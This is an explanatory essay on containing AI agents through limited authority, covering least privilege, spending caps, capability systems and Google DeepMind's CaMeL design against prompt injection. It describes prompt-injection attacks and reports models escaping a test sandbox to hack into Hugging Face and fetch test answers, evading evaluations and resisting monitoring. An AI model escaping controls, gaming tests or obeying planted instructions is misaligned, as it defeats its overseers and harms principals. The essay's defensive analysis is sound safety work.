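# Limiting the authority of AI agents as a substitute for verifying their alignment

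## What it means to limit an agent's authority

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model acts through tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment service, over many steps. The agent's authority is everything it can cause to happen through the access it holds, either directly or through other programs and people. Limiting that authority means deciding in advance what the agent can reach, spend and destroy, and enforcing those limits in software outside the model. Companies do this with familiar controls, such as restricting accounts, capping spending, keeping backups and requiring a second person's approval. They have a further reason to limit agents, because nobody can yet verify what goals an agent will act on.

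*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report that lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The first is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when other software, which engineers call scaffolding, turns some of that text into actions. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools.

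The two parts work in a loop. The scaffolding gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, the scaffolding runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of a request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary. That one instruction can lead the agent to search the mailbox, retrieve messages and write to the user's disk, although the user has specified none of these steps in detail.

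A manufacturer might use a purchasing agent that reads email from suppliers, edits the company's stock and supplier database, and places orders. If a manager tells it to reorder ball bearings, the agent might look up the current count, search the inbox for quotations, compare prices, order from the cheapest supplier and write the delivery date into the database. The manufacturer is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that bears the loss when something goes wrong.

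Each of those steps needs a credential, such as a password or a digital token, which the mail server or the database checks before it responds. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can get access. A user can delegate access so that the agent acts on the user's behalf, or the organisation can give the agent its own identity. Either way, the issuer usually fixes the access beforehand, and the model plans without information about what that access is. The database checks whether the credential permits an edit but has no information about why the model is making it, so a permitted edit goes through even if it will seriously harm the company.

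### How agents do harm

An agent can have the wrong goals. An aligned agent pursues what its principal wants, even when nobody checks. A purchasing agent rewarded in training for low unit prices might instead buy six years' worth of bearings to get the bulk discount. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) collects real cases that AI companies encountered in the summer of 2026. Two OpenAI models working on a cybersecurity challenge escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to retrieve answers to the test. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found an internet connection its testers had not intended and searched for answers on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. In both cases, the models pursued the result by a route their developers had not wanted, which did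 not require malice.

An agent with the right goals can also make mistakes. It might read a quotation for 500 boxes as one for 500 pieces. Agents act in a sequence of steps, so an error in one can affect the next. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about automated incident response, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make matters worse by taking further actions based on it. A wrong stock count in the manufacturer's database would distort every later order until somebody counted the stock by hand.

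The remaining danger is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in material that an agent reads and the agent obeys it as an instruction. This works because the model receives its principal's request, a supplier's email and the output of its tools all as text, and nothing reliably marks which words carry the principal's authority. A fraudulent supplier could end an invoice with a line telling the agent to change the bank details on file. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack of this kind on GitHub, where an instruction in a public repository (a project's store of code) led an agent to read and publish its user's private repositories.

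Christodorescu and colleagues point out that filtering out every instruction that arrives this way would break the agent. An agent learns how to use a tool by reading its documentation, and an agent summarising one problem report may rightly turn to a second report that the first depends on. Useful changes of course differ from hostile ones in where the text came from and how much it changes what the agent does, and present systems track the origin of text badly. NIST also includes earlier attacks, in which someone corrupts the training data or places a hidden backdoor in the model. It treats misaligned behaviour by uncompromised models as a separate risk, which protection from outsiders would not remove.

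### Authority, ability and alignment

A model's authority is what it is permitted to do, which differs from what it has the skill to do. The same model can summarise a program or rewrite it, but *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that summarising code requires different authority from editing it, and that recommending a change to a firewall requires different authority from deploying one. Even a clumsy model with an administrator's password can delete every record in a supplier database, which a brilliant model cannot do through read-only access.

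Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority at a given moment as the set of operation-resource pairs, such as "edit, supplier table", that the agent can cause the surrounding system to perform. Effective authority can therefore exceed the agent's own permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes two ways this happens. An agent may lack access to sensitive data but be able to approve someone else's access, or it may influence another agent that holds permissions it lacks. If the manufacturer's payment agent pays whatever the supplier table lists, a purchasing agent that can edit the table can redirect payments without any access to the bank.

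A skilled agent can also gain authority that nobody granted it. OpenAI's models had no permission to leave their test environment, but they were skilled enough to find a flaw in it and get out. A list of permissions therefore describes what an agent can do only as long as the agent can't get around the software that enforces the list.

Alignment is the hardest of the three to establish. A company can look up an agent's permissions and test its skill, but no available test shows what the agent will pursue after testing ends. The Singapore Consensus reports that behaviour that undermines human control is now a major practical obstacle to safety testing, and it calls for methods that still work when a model can tell it is being evaluated. Such a model may behave well only during the test. Reading a model's written reasoning also helps less than it used to. Lindsey (2026), writing in *Interpretability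 team priorities update* for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, expects this kind of monitoring to degrade as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A developer also cannot point to the training as proof of alignment. Alignment training often generalises poorly, according to Lindsey, and efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Christodorescu and colleagues argue more generally that a model trained never to do something will refrain only with some probability, which depends on its inputs. If such a safeguard refuses 99 forbidden requests in 100, an attacker can keep searching for one it allows.

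None of this shows that current models are badly aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), judged most language models of the time to be "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. His favourable judgement may well have been right, but it was an expert's opinion based on observed behaviour, and a company about to give an agent its payment card would want stronger evidence.

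### Making the damage bearable

Limiting an agent's authority makes the safety of a deployment depend less on judging whether the agent is aligned. The principal works out the worst the agent could do with its access, then cuts that access until the worst case is a loss the principal could bear. This calculation doesn't depend on the agent's goals, so the same limit applies whether the agent is misaligned, mistaken or hijacked. Muruaga (2026) applies this reasoning to prompt injection in *Bounded Agents*, arguing that planted instructions pose a risk only if the agent has the authority to carry them out.

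The GitHub attack shows how much unnecessary authority an agent can have. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a common type of access token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can reach. To summarise one repository's open problem reports, the agent needs only two read-only tools in that repository. A token limited to that access would have stopped the attack, but it would also have stopped the agent from fixing the user's code later.

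The proposal's older root is in computer security. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles for computers that many people used at once. One principle was that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They reasoned that an accident or error does less damage in a program with less access, and that there are fewer programs to audit when someone suspects the misuse of a privilege. Both reasons hold even when nobody knows why a program went wrong, so the rule applies readily to agents. Their vocabulary is harder to apply because they call any entity that receives authorisations a principal, so in their terms the purchasing agent could itself be one.

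Organisations have rarely followed the rule even with conventional software. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a survey of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. Agents make the rule harder to follow. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, whereas an agent's needs depend on its user's latest request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on problem report 745, which requires write access to one comment box, and then to summarise the same report, which requires no write access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers give agents broad sets of tools and credentials at the start because agents are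 valuable for their flexibility.

The other root is philosophical. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked how a project could keep a machine far more intelligent than people from harming the project's interests. He argued that watching the machine during development would not show that it was safe, because a system capable of strategy could behave well until it no longer had to. He divided the remaining methods into two classes. "Motivation selection" shapes what the system wants. "Capability control" limits what it can do, so that it poses no threat "whatever its motivations might be", as Danaher put it in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014). Bostrom uses "capability" to mean power in general, whereas in computer security the word is a term from access rights for an unforgeable token that names one resource and the permitted operations on it.

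Capability control covers more than limits on authority. Bostrom included "stunting", which reduces a system's intellect or information and so mostly cuts its ability, and "incentive methods", which reward good conduct and so work only if the system values the reward. His "tripwires" shut a system down when they detect signs of danger. "Boxing", the method most similar to an access limit, lets the system affect the world only through restricted channels. Bostrom thought boxing was useful as an extra precaution but doubted it would be enough, partly because a superintelligence might persuade its human gatekeepers to let it out.

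*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group commentary on the chapter, raises the further worry that control of this kind may only stall a dangerous system until a less careful developer builds an unconstrained one. It also offers a reply, that a constrained system might be almost as useful as one that shared its owner's goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. Both the worry and the reply concern a machine whose escape would be a catastrophe for everyone. The manufacturer has a smaller problem because it can quantify most of what its purchasing agent could lose. How far limits can replace trust as agents become more capable is still disputed.

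### Four limits on a purchasing agent

Without limits, the purchasing agent would use the purchasing manager's login, with access to the whole mailbox, every table in the database and the company's payment card. The manufacturer can narrow this first through access rights, for example by letting the agent read only the inbox that suppliers write to, and edit stock levels but not bank details. If an invoice contained a planted instruction to change an account number, the database would then reject the change even if the model followed the instruction.

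Simple access rights determine which operations an agent can perform, but not how often or on what scale. An agent with permission to order bearings, for example, could order a million of them. A spending cap limits how much the agent can spend on each order, or on all orders in a day or month. Similar caps can limit computing time or the number of emails sent.

Money is a poor measure of some losses. If the agent overwrites a stock count, the manufacturer can restore last night's backup, but if the agent emails a confidential price list to a competitor, the manufacturer cannot get it back. The manufacturer can therefore keep a running budget for irreversible actions, measured by the loss that would remain after it had recovered everything it could. Once the agent has used up the budget for the period, it can continue only with work that the manufacturer can undo.

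The last limit is an approval gate, a point where an action waits until a person or another program allows it. The manufacturer might require approval for any order from a new supplier. A gate lets the company give the agent a wider range of work than it would let the agent do unattended, but someone has to spend time and attention on the approvals.

Suppose all four limits are in place, and the agent orders slightly inferior bearings at a slightly inflated price, from a familiar supplier and within its budgets. No limit stops the order, because placing such orders is the agent's job. Security specialists already knew this problem from human staff. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) observed that technical measures may prevent people from performing unauthorised acts, but not acts that their jobs entitle them to perform.

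## What a limit can guarantee without knowing the agent's goals

A limit on authority caps the harm an agent can do to its principal, whatever the agent's goals. Whether to deploy the agent also depends on how much it benefits the principal when it behaves well and how often it misbehaves.

### When deployment pays

Let B be the benefit over some period if the agent behaves, L the loss if it does not, and p the probability that it misbehaves for any reason. The principal's expected gain is (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive when

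p < B/(B + L).

Alignment work, such as better training, lowers p. Limits lower L, so the principal can tolerate a higher p. Either can turn a bad deployment into a good one, and in this sense limits can substitute for alignment.

Suppose a manufacturer lets its purchasing agent order only from known suppliers and under a tight spending cap. The agent saves $8,000 in a month when it behaves and can lose at most $5,000 in a month when it misbehaves. If p is the probability that it misbehaves in a given month, the company would come out ahead on average as long as p is below 8,000/13,000, or about 62%. Now suppose the agent gets the purchasing manager's login instead. It could save $40,000 a month by also handling new suppliers and payments, but it could lose $500,000. The company would then come out ahead on average only if p is below 40,000/540,000, or about 7%.

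The company needs much less evidence to show that p is below 62% than to show that it is below 7.4%. An agent that misbehaved in 62% of months would have only a 2% chance of getting through a four-month trial without misbehaving, so four clean months would be good evidence that p is lower. To rule out a p of 7.4% with 95% confidence, the company would need 39 clean months. Both figures assume that the agent will act after the trial as it did during it, which nobody can verify.

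Broad access can make money on average and still be the worse choice. At a p of 7%, the manager's login yields an average gain of $2,200 a month, but narrow access yields $7,090. The two yield the same average gain at a p of about 6%. If the agent is very reliable, with a p of 1%, the company gives up almost $27,000 a month by refusing the login.

The limit therefore guarantees that a bad month costs no more than $5,000. It doesn't guarantee that the agent is worth having, because an agent that misbehaved every month would lose that amount each time. The manufacturer still needs an estimate of p, but a rough one is enough if the limits are tight.

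Averages can also mislead. A 2% monthly chance of losing $500,000 costs $10,000 a month on average, but a company with $300,000 in the bank would go bankrupt the first time it happened. Such a company should reduce L to a loss it could survive before comparing expected gains.

p also depends on L. A fraudster will work harder to hijack an agent that can pay out $500,000 than one that can only order a few boxes of bearings, so a tight limit may lower p too. If the agent is waiting for more authority before it misbehaves, as Bostrom feared a strategic system could, years of good conduct under a $5,000 limit are weak evidence of what it would do under a $500,000 limit.

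### What the bound on the loss assumes

The $5,000 figure depends on four assumptions.

**Every action must pass the check.** A cap inside the manufacturer's ordering system doesn't limit orders the agent places by email. If suppliers treat an informal email as a firm order, the agent can spend money that the system doesn't count.

**The agent cannot change the check.** If the cap is a number in a database that the agent can edit, the agent can raise it. The cap also fails if the agent can get another program, or someone in the IT department, to raise it.

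The guarantee holds only if losses add up the way the company assumed. Ten agents with a $5,000 limit each can lose $50,000 between them. Some losses grow faster than the number of agents, as when several small shortages together stop a production line.

The guarantee assumes that permitted actions are harmless, or that the company has included their harm in L. A cap on the price of bearings does not limit the damage when a cheap bearing fails in a customer's machine.

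Engineers can test whether any of an agent's actions go unchecked and whether the agent can alter the check, although a more skilled agent may find a way around it that they missed. Software tests cannot show how losses combine or which permitted actions do harm, because both depend on the business.

Even a small chance that these assumptions fail matters a great deal when failure would turn a small loss into a very large one. Suppose that when the purchasing agent misbehaves, there is a 1% chance that the limit fails and the loss is $500,000 instead of $5,000. The expected loss from misbehaviour roughly doubles to $9,950, and the tolerable p falls from 62% to 45%. If the limit fails 10% of the time, the expected loss is $54,500 and the tolerable p is 13%. The company would then need nearly as much confidence in the agent as it would need to give it the manager's login, but would get a fifth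 of the benefit.

### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

One detailed proposal for meeting these conditions is Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, from Cloudflare, a network and security company. Silverlock observes that much current work tries to make each access decision smarter. He would rather reduce what the agent can do, so that there is less to judge.

In Silverlock's design, a person first approves a template for a type of task. When a task starts, software compares the template with the permissions of whoever started the task and gives the agent only what both allow. The agent can use less but cannot obtain more during the task. Software outside the model then checks each action against the agent's identity, its task and the sensitive data it has already accessed. Silverlock calls this last part a "Trust Ratchet" because the agent's authority can shrink during a task but cannot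 grow back.

His example is an agent that compares a payment processor's nightly report with two company ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. At the start, the agent can also open support cases with the processor. When it requests the report, the surrounding software closes the routes to the processor and its support desk before passing the report to the model. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey, but the software rejects the request, and the network would separately refuse a direct connection. The agent can't hide the history in its summary either, because the summary has fixed fields for a status and some totals, with no space for free text.

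"Nothing here relied on the model behaving," Silverlock writes. He says this holds only if no program or network traffic can bypass the checkpoints and the system that coordinates them blocks everything when it fails. He also accepts that the ratchet does not make every permitted output safe, since data could still leak if an attacker controlled the finance team's channel or if the company had allowed too much detail in the summary. A crude ratchet would also block harmless work along with attacks. The paper presents an architecture and a hypothetical case, but it does not measure how many attacks the design stops or how much useful work it prevents.

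The design also assumes that one person's permissions govern the task. Silverlock describes an agent that serves both Alice, who may see revenue figures, and Bob, who may not. If the agent uses the figures it read for Alice to answer Bob, it leaks them. If it uses only what both may see, it becomes much less useful to Alice. Silverlock doubts that anyone can yet build a complete solution. He cites *CI-Work*, a 2026 benchmark of simulated office tasks, which measured privacy-violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9%. An agent shared in this way may have no single L, because what counts as a loss depends on who receives the answer.

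### How tight to make the limit

The choice so far has been between two fixed packages of access. A spending cap can be set at any amount, and economists have a theory of where to set it. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) traces the theory to Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis, which described the basic problem. A principal wants to give a better-informed agent room to find the best action, but the agent may use that room to pursue its own objectives. Melumad and Shibano (1991) and Alonso and Matouschek (2008) developed the theory for decisions on a continuous scale.

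In the standard example, applied to the purchasing agent, the right order size, x, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 1,000 boxes. Only the agent knows x. It wants to order b more than the right amount, so b measures its misalignment. The manufacturer's loss is the square of the error, so an error of 200 boxes is four times as bad as an error of 100. The manufacturer can't reward or punish the agent, but it can restrict which orders the agent may place.

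Without a cap, the agent always orders x + b, and the loss is b². With a cap, the agent orders x + b or the cap, whichever is smaller. The manufacturer's best cap equals the average right order across the cases where the agent hits it. If the cap is c, the agent hits it whenever x is between c − b and 1. The average right order in that range is (1 + c − b)/2, which equals c when c = 1 − b.

When x is below 1 − 2b, the cap has no effect and the loss is still b², which contributes b²(1 − 2b) to the expected loss. When x is above 1 − 2b, the agent orders 1 − b, which differs from the right amount by between −b and b and adds 2b³/3. The expected loss under this cap is therefore b² − 4b³/3.

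At b = 0.1, the best cap is 0.9, or 900 boxes. It reduces the expected loss only from 0.0100 to 0.0087, because a slightly misaligned agent mostly orders sensible amounts. At b = 0.4, the best cap is 0.6, and it cuts the expected loss by more than half, from 0.16 to 0.075. When b reaches 1/2, the best cap falls to 1/2 and the agent always orders the maximum, so the manufacturer does just as well by fixing every order at 500 boxes, for an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. For any larger b, giving the agent discretion still offers no benefit over that fixed order.

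A cap designed for one degree of misalignment can do badly with another:

| Agent's excess, b | No cap | Cap at 0.9 | Cap at 0.6 | Every order fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0267 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 | 0.1600 | 0.1017 | 0.0747 | 0.0833 |

If the manufacturer mistakes a badly misaligned agent for a mildly misaligned one and sets the cap at 0.9, it does worse than if it had given the agent no discretion. If it makes the opposite mistake and caps a nearly aligned agent at 0.6, it does worse than with no cap. Choosing a good limit therefore requires estimating how misaligned the agent is.

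The manufacturer can get a modest guarantee without such an estimate. However many extra boxes the agent wants, a cap at 0.6 keeps the expected loss at or below 0.093, and a cap at 0.9 keeps it at or below 0.243. The best guarantee against an unknown b comes from fixing every order at 0.5, which limits the loss to 0.083. But the agent then has no choice over the size of the order, so the manufacturer gains nothing from what the agent knows. To benefit from that knowledge, the manufacturer has to bet that b is small enough.

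A simple cap is not always the best rule. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates a condition from Alonso and Matouschek that uses a quantity called the backward bias. The backward bias at x is the gap between what the agent wants at x and the average of what the principal wants at x and below, multiplied by the probability of being at x or below. If this quantity curves upward as x rises, the best rule permits a single action, one unbroken range of actions, or nothing. In the bearings example it equals x²/2 + bx, which curves upward, so a cap is enough. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) gives conditions under which the best rule instead permits two separate ranges. For example, a manufacturer might allow orders below 300 boxes or above 700, so an agent that wants slightly too much must choose between ordering less and ordering far more than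 it wants.

A cap can also rule out an order that both the manufacturer and the agent would prefer, as when the right order is 950 boxes and the cap is 900. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) examines whether a principal can do better by linking two decisions. In one of its cases, the best rule fixes the sum of the two actions and lets the agent choose the difference.

Suppose the agent orders two sizes of bearing and wants the same excess of each, and the manufacturer fixes the combined order at 1,000 boxes. The agent has no reason to favour either size, so it divides the boxes just as a well-informed manager would. The expected loss over both sizes is 1/12, half the loss from two fixed orders of 500, and it is the same for every value of b. The manufacturer gains from the agent's knowledge without knowing how misaligned the agent is, but it does need to know that the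 misalignment is equal for both sizes. An agent working for a supplier that makes only one size would skew the split toward that size, which would harm the manufacturer.

### What the delegation model leaves out

The exact caps depend on convenient assumptions. *Random Cap* (2026), which studies rules that draw the cap at random, shares two of them, squared losses and a constant bias, and discusses what each one does. Squared losses mainly make the mathematics tractable. A constant bias is more restrictive economically. If the bias varies with the situation, the best rule may need a random lower bound as well as a random cap.

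A constant bias is a poor description of an AI agent. The purchasing agent might order the right amount for eleven months, with zero bias, and then obey an attacker's planted instruction in the twelfth. A cap also protects only against excess, so an agent that wanted to deprive the production line of bearings could order none without reaching the cap. The B, L, p calculation is a better description of rare and serious misbehaviour, while the delegation model suits an agent whose decisions are all slightly biased in the same direction.

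In the model, the agent also cannot get around the limit, because it can choose only from the orders the manufacturer permits and has no other way to buy bearings. Its bias is a known number, so it has no reason to appear better aligned than it is. Both simplifications make the limit look more effective, because in practice an agent may get around a cap or behave well until somebody raises it.

Later work has dropped some of the original assumptions, but it still requires the principal to know the agent's bias. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) looks for good rules for a principal that doesn't know how likely each action is to be the right one. Its solution lets the agent choose from a range whose upper end is drawn at random, and the formula for that draw includes the agent's bias. It is apparently easier for a principal to do without knowing how many bearings it will need than without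 knowing how far the agent's wishes differ from its own.

### Models as insiders

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, published in October, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella (2026) points out that engineers could trace the behaviour of traditional software to a particular piece of code but can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or internal settings. Companies are giving such models sensitive data and important work all the same. His answer is to set aside the problem of alignment, start with containment and "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

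Nadella proposes that companies treat a model as an insider risk, security staff's term for people who already have legitimate access. This does not presume malice, since any capable insider can make a mistake or come under someone else's control. Companies also have decades of practice in giving insiders an identity, restricting their privileges and recording what they do. He places the controls outside the model, citing a principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He has doubts about using one model to supervise another, because a company can end up with one opaque system monitoring a second.

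Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, described the essay as a set of seven rules. The rule in her headline is that a company should assume from the start that the model is compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. Such a brake can limit only harm that hasn't happened yet. Silverlock warns that an agent with a database connection and a route to the internet can copy out a table before controls built for human speed react. The brake therefore can't replace limits that apply before each action.

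Nadella repeated the argument at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney in November. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) supports it with a comparison to banking, where a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights over the treasury account. The comparison separates ability from authority, but it makes the agent look easier to manage than it is. A bank relies on its permissions and also on the analyst's fear of losing a career and going to prison for theft. An agent may have nothing comparable to lose, so a company can't count on deterrence to stop what its limits fail to block.

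Starting with containment makes sense when a company can reduce L at once and cannot verify p at all. The company must still decide how much authority to grant, and in the delegation model it cannot choose well without some idea of how misaligned the agent is. Nadella puts alignment second, but his programme includes ways to form such an idea. He wants companies to test the whole system continuously, including its failures, and he calls readable model reasoning "non-negotiable" while conceding that it is not dependable evidence.

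Microsoft is also trying to influence how its models behave. Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026, about a month before Nadella's essay. The code covers the company's in-house MAI models (Gibson 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The 37-page document is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It takes priority over users' preferences and over any task (Сизов 2026, *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*). It forbids the models to use deception, collusion or other means to escape human control, so that authorised people can always direct, change or shut them down.

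*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reported a further requirement that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This requirement is much weaker than full alignment. A purchasing agent could prefer the wrong bearings and still meet it, as long as it stopped at its cap. This behaviour would be especially valuable to a company that relies on limits, because an agent that never looked for a way around them would remove one of the main causes of their failure. In the earlier calculation, a limit that failed in 10% of cases of misbehaviour reduced the tolerable p from 62% to 13%.

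An agent with this habit may leave the factory without bearings because it stops at its cap. The habit would also do nothing about limits that fail for other reasons, such as a mistake in the company's own software, and a hijacked agent might lose it along with its other good conduct. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when THE Journal described it, so there was no evidence of how reliably a model trained on the code would stop at a limit when that meant failing a task. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in the summer faced the same choice and went around a restriction rather than fail.

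## Narrow access rights for tools and data

The most direct way to reduce the losses the purchasing agent could cause is to give it less access. Most computer systems make this awkward because they assign access by account rather than by task. A program running under the purchasing manager's account can open any file the manager can, just by naming it. Security engineers call this ambient authority because the program has it regardless of its current task.

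### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about ambient authority at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers who used its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the records.

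The customer had no access to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its own access for someone who lacks it. The compiler had one source of authority for the statistics and another, from the customer, for the debugging output, but it had no way to indicate which one it was using.

The obvious repairs did not work well. The compiler could not refuse to write debugging output in that directory, because some customers might have good reason to put files there. The engineers added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

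An AI purchasing agent with the manager's login is in the same position as the compiler. It gets its task from the manager and its account numbers from suppliers' invoices, but the payment system checks only the login. The agent is also easier to misdirect, because a language model can take a whole new task from the text it reads, while the compiler took only a file name from the customer.

### Capabilities

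Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each stand for one resource and the operations permitted on it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the customer gives it another for the debugging output. A customer who lacks a capability for the billing file can't pass one to the compiler. Each capability both identifies a file and authorises the compiler to write to it, so the compiler doesn't need to inspect file names.

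The idea dates from the mid-1960s, when engineers were designing computers that many people could use at once. Each computation would run with a list of capabilities and could do only what the list allowed. It could also remove some of the rights from a capability before passing it to a subordinate computation, so that the subordinate could, for example, run a piece of code but not read it. This reduction in rights is called attenuation. A purchasing agent that can edit the stock table could use attenuation to give a helper agent read-only access to the table.

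Most organisations instead use access control lists. Each list belongs to a file or database and names the accounts that may use it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argued that access lists and capabilities behave differently in practice, though many people had thought them equivalent because they can record the same permissions. With access lists, a program can name a resource without having been given any right to it, which is how the compiler overwrote the billing file. Someone also has to keep the lists up to date, so they usually name long-lived accounts, whereas a capability system can give each running program its own permissions. This matters for agents because they may start hundreds of short tasks a day, and no administrator will write a new list entry for each one.

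Miller and colleagues accepted critics' claim that a capability cannot literally be taken back, but showed how to cut off the access it provides. The manufacturer could give its agent a capability for a small forwarding program that passes requests on to the supplier database. When the task ends, the manufacturer tells the forwarder to stop. The agent still has its capability but can no longer use it to reach the database, and neither can any helper that received it from the agent. Revoking access this way does not recover data the agent has already copied.

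A sandbox is a coarser version of the same idea. It limits a program to certain files and network connections for as long as the program runs. This suits an agent that edits code in one folder. The purchasing agent needs the supplier inbox and the ordering system to do its job, so its sandbox would have to include both. The sandbox would then allow an order planted by an attacker as well as one the manager wanted. Sandboxes also have flaws, such as the one OpenAI's models used to leave their test environment.

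### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Even with precise capabilities, the purchasing agent still has the right to pay suppliers, and planted text could make it pay the wrong one. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", a design that limits which data can influence which action. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how these parts work together.

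Suppose the manager asks for 40 boxes of standard bearings from the approved supplier with this week's lowest quotation, at no more than $60 a box. A model called the planner receives this request and descriptions of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python programming language:

1. Read the approved suppliers and their account numbers from the company's own table.
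2. Fetch this week's email from each supplier.
3. Ask the reader, a separate model, to extract the price from each email.
4. Choose the supplier with the lowest price, if that price is $60 or less.
5. Order 40 boxes and pay the account number from the table.

The reader sees the emails but has no tools and can return only a price. If an email contains an instruction to change the supplier's bank details, the reader cannot carry it out. The interpreter stores the price as a variable without showing it to the planner, so the planted instruction never reaches the model that decides what to do.

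As the interpreter runs the program, it tags every value with its origin and who may read it. A value calculated from several others inherits their origins. Debenedetti and colleagues call these tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe data, and the system checks them against a separate policy to decide whether to allow an action.

The interpreter applies that policy before every tool call. A policy is a short function that receives the tool, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". One sample rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. The manufacturer could not use that rule because it gets prices from suppliers' emails. It could instead require the account number to come from its own table and the price to stay within the manager's limit. If a badly written plan took an account number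 from an email, the tag would identify the source and the interpreter would block the payment.

Separating the planner from the reader makes such rules usable. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), a mathematical treatment of agents and information flow, gives the example of a policy that allows an email only if its subject and body are trusted. An ordinary agent could never satisfy this policy after reading anything from outside, because the same model reads and writes everything, and all its output might depend on the untrusted text. In CaMeL, the planner can write the message without having seen that text.

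Planted text can still corrupt the data. A dishonest supplier on the approved list could hide an instruction that makes the reader report a lower price than the one quoted, and the program would then choose that supplier. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect called branch steering. If a plan calls for a backup supplier when the first is out of stock, an email can determine which supplier gets the order, but it cannot add a payment that the plan did not contain.

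The tags can also be wrong. In the bearings program, the account number comes from the company's table, but prices in emails determine which one the program selects. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect influences like this, so a value can keep a trusted tag when it shouldn't. They also found that information can leak when the system repeatedly retries a plan that a policy has blocked. Better software could track more of these influences, but a policy that blocked every payment affected by an email would also prevent the program from doing its task of buying from the cheapest supplier.

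CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a plan that lacks a required approval may run for a long time before it fails. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software turns the plan into a map of every state the program could pass through, then searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which can try again. This method can also enforce rules about a complete task, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every ticket it opens. It simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

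### Checking calls without rebuilding the agent

CaMeL requires rebuilding an agent around plans written in advance, and some tasks fail because the right next step depends on what the agent finds. Progent and AgentCap keep the existing agent and add a check between the model and its tools.

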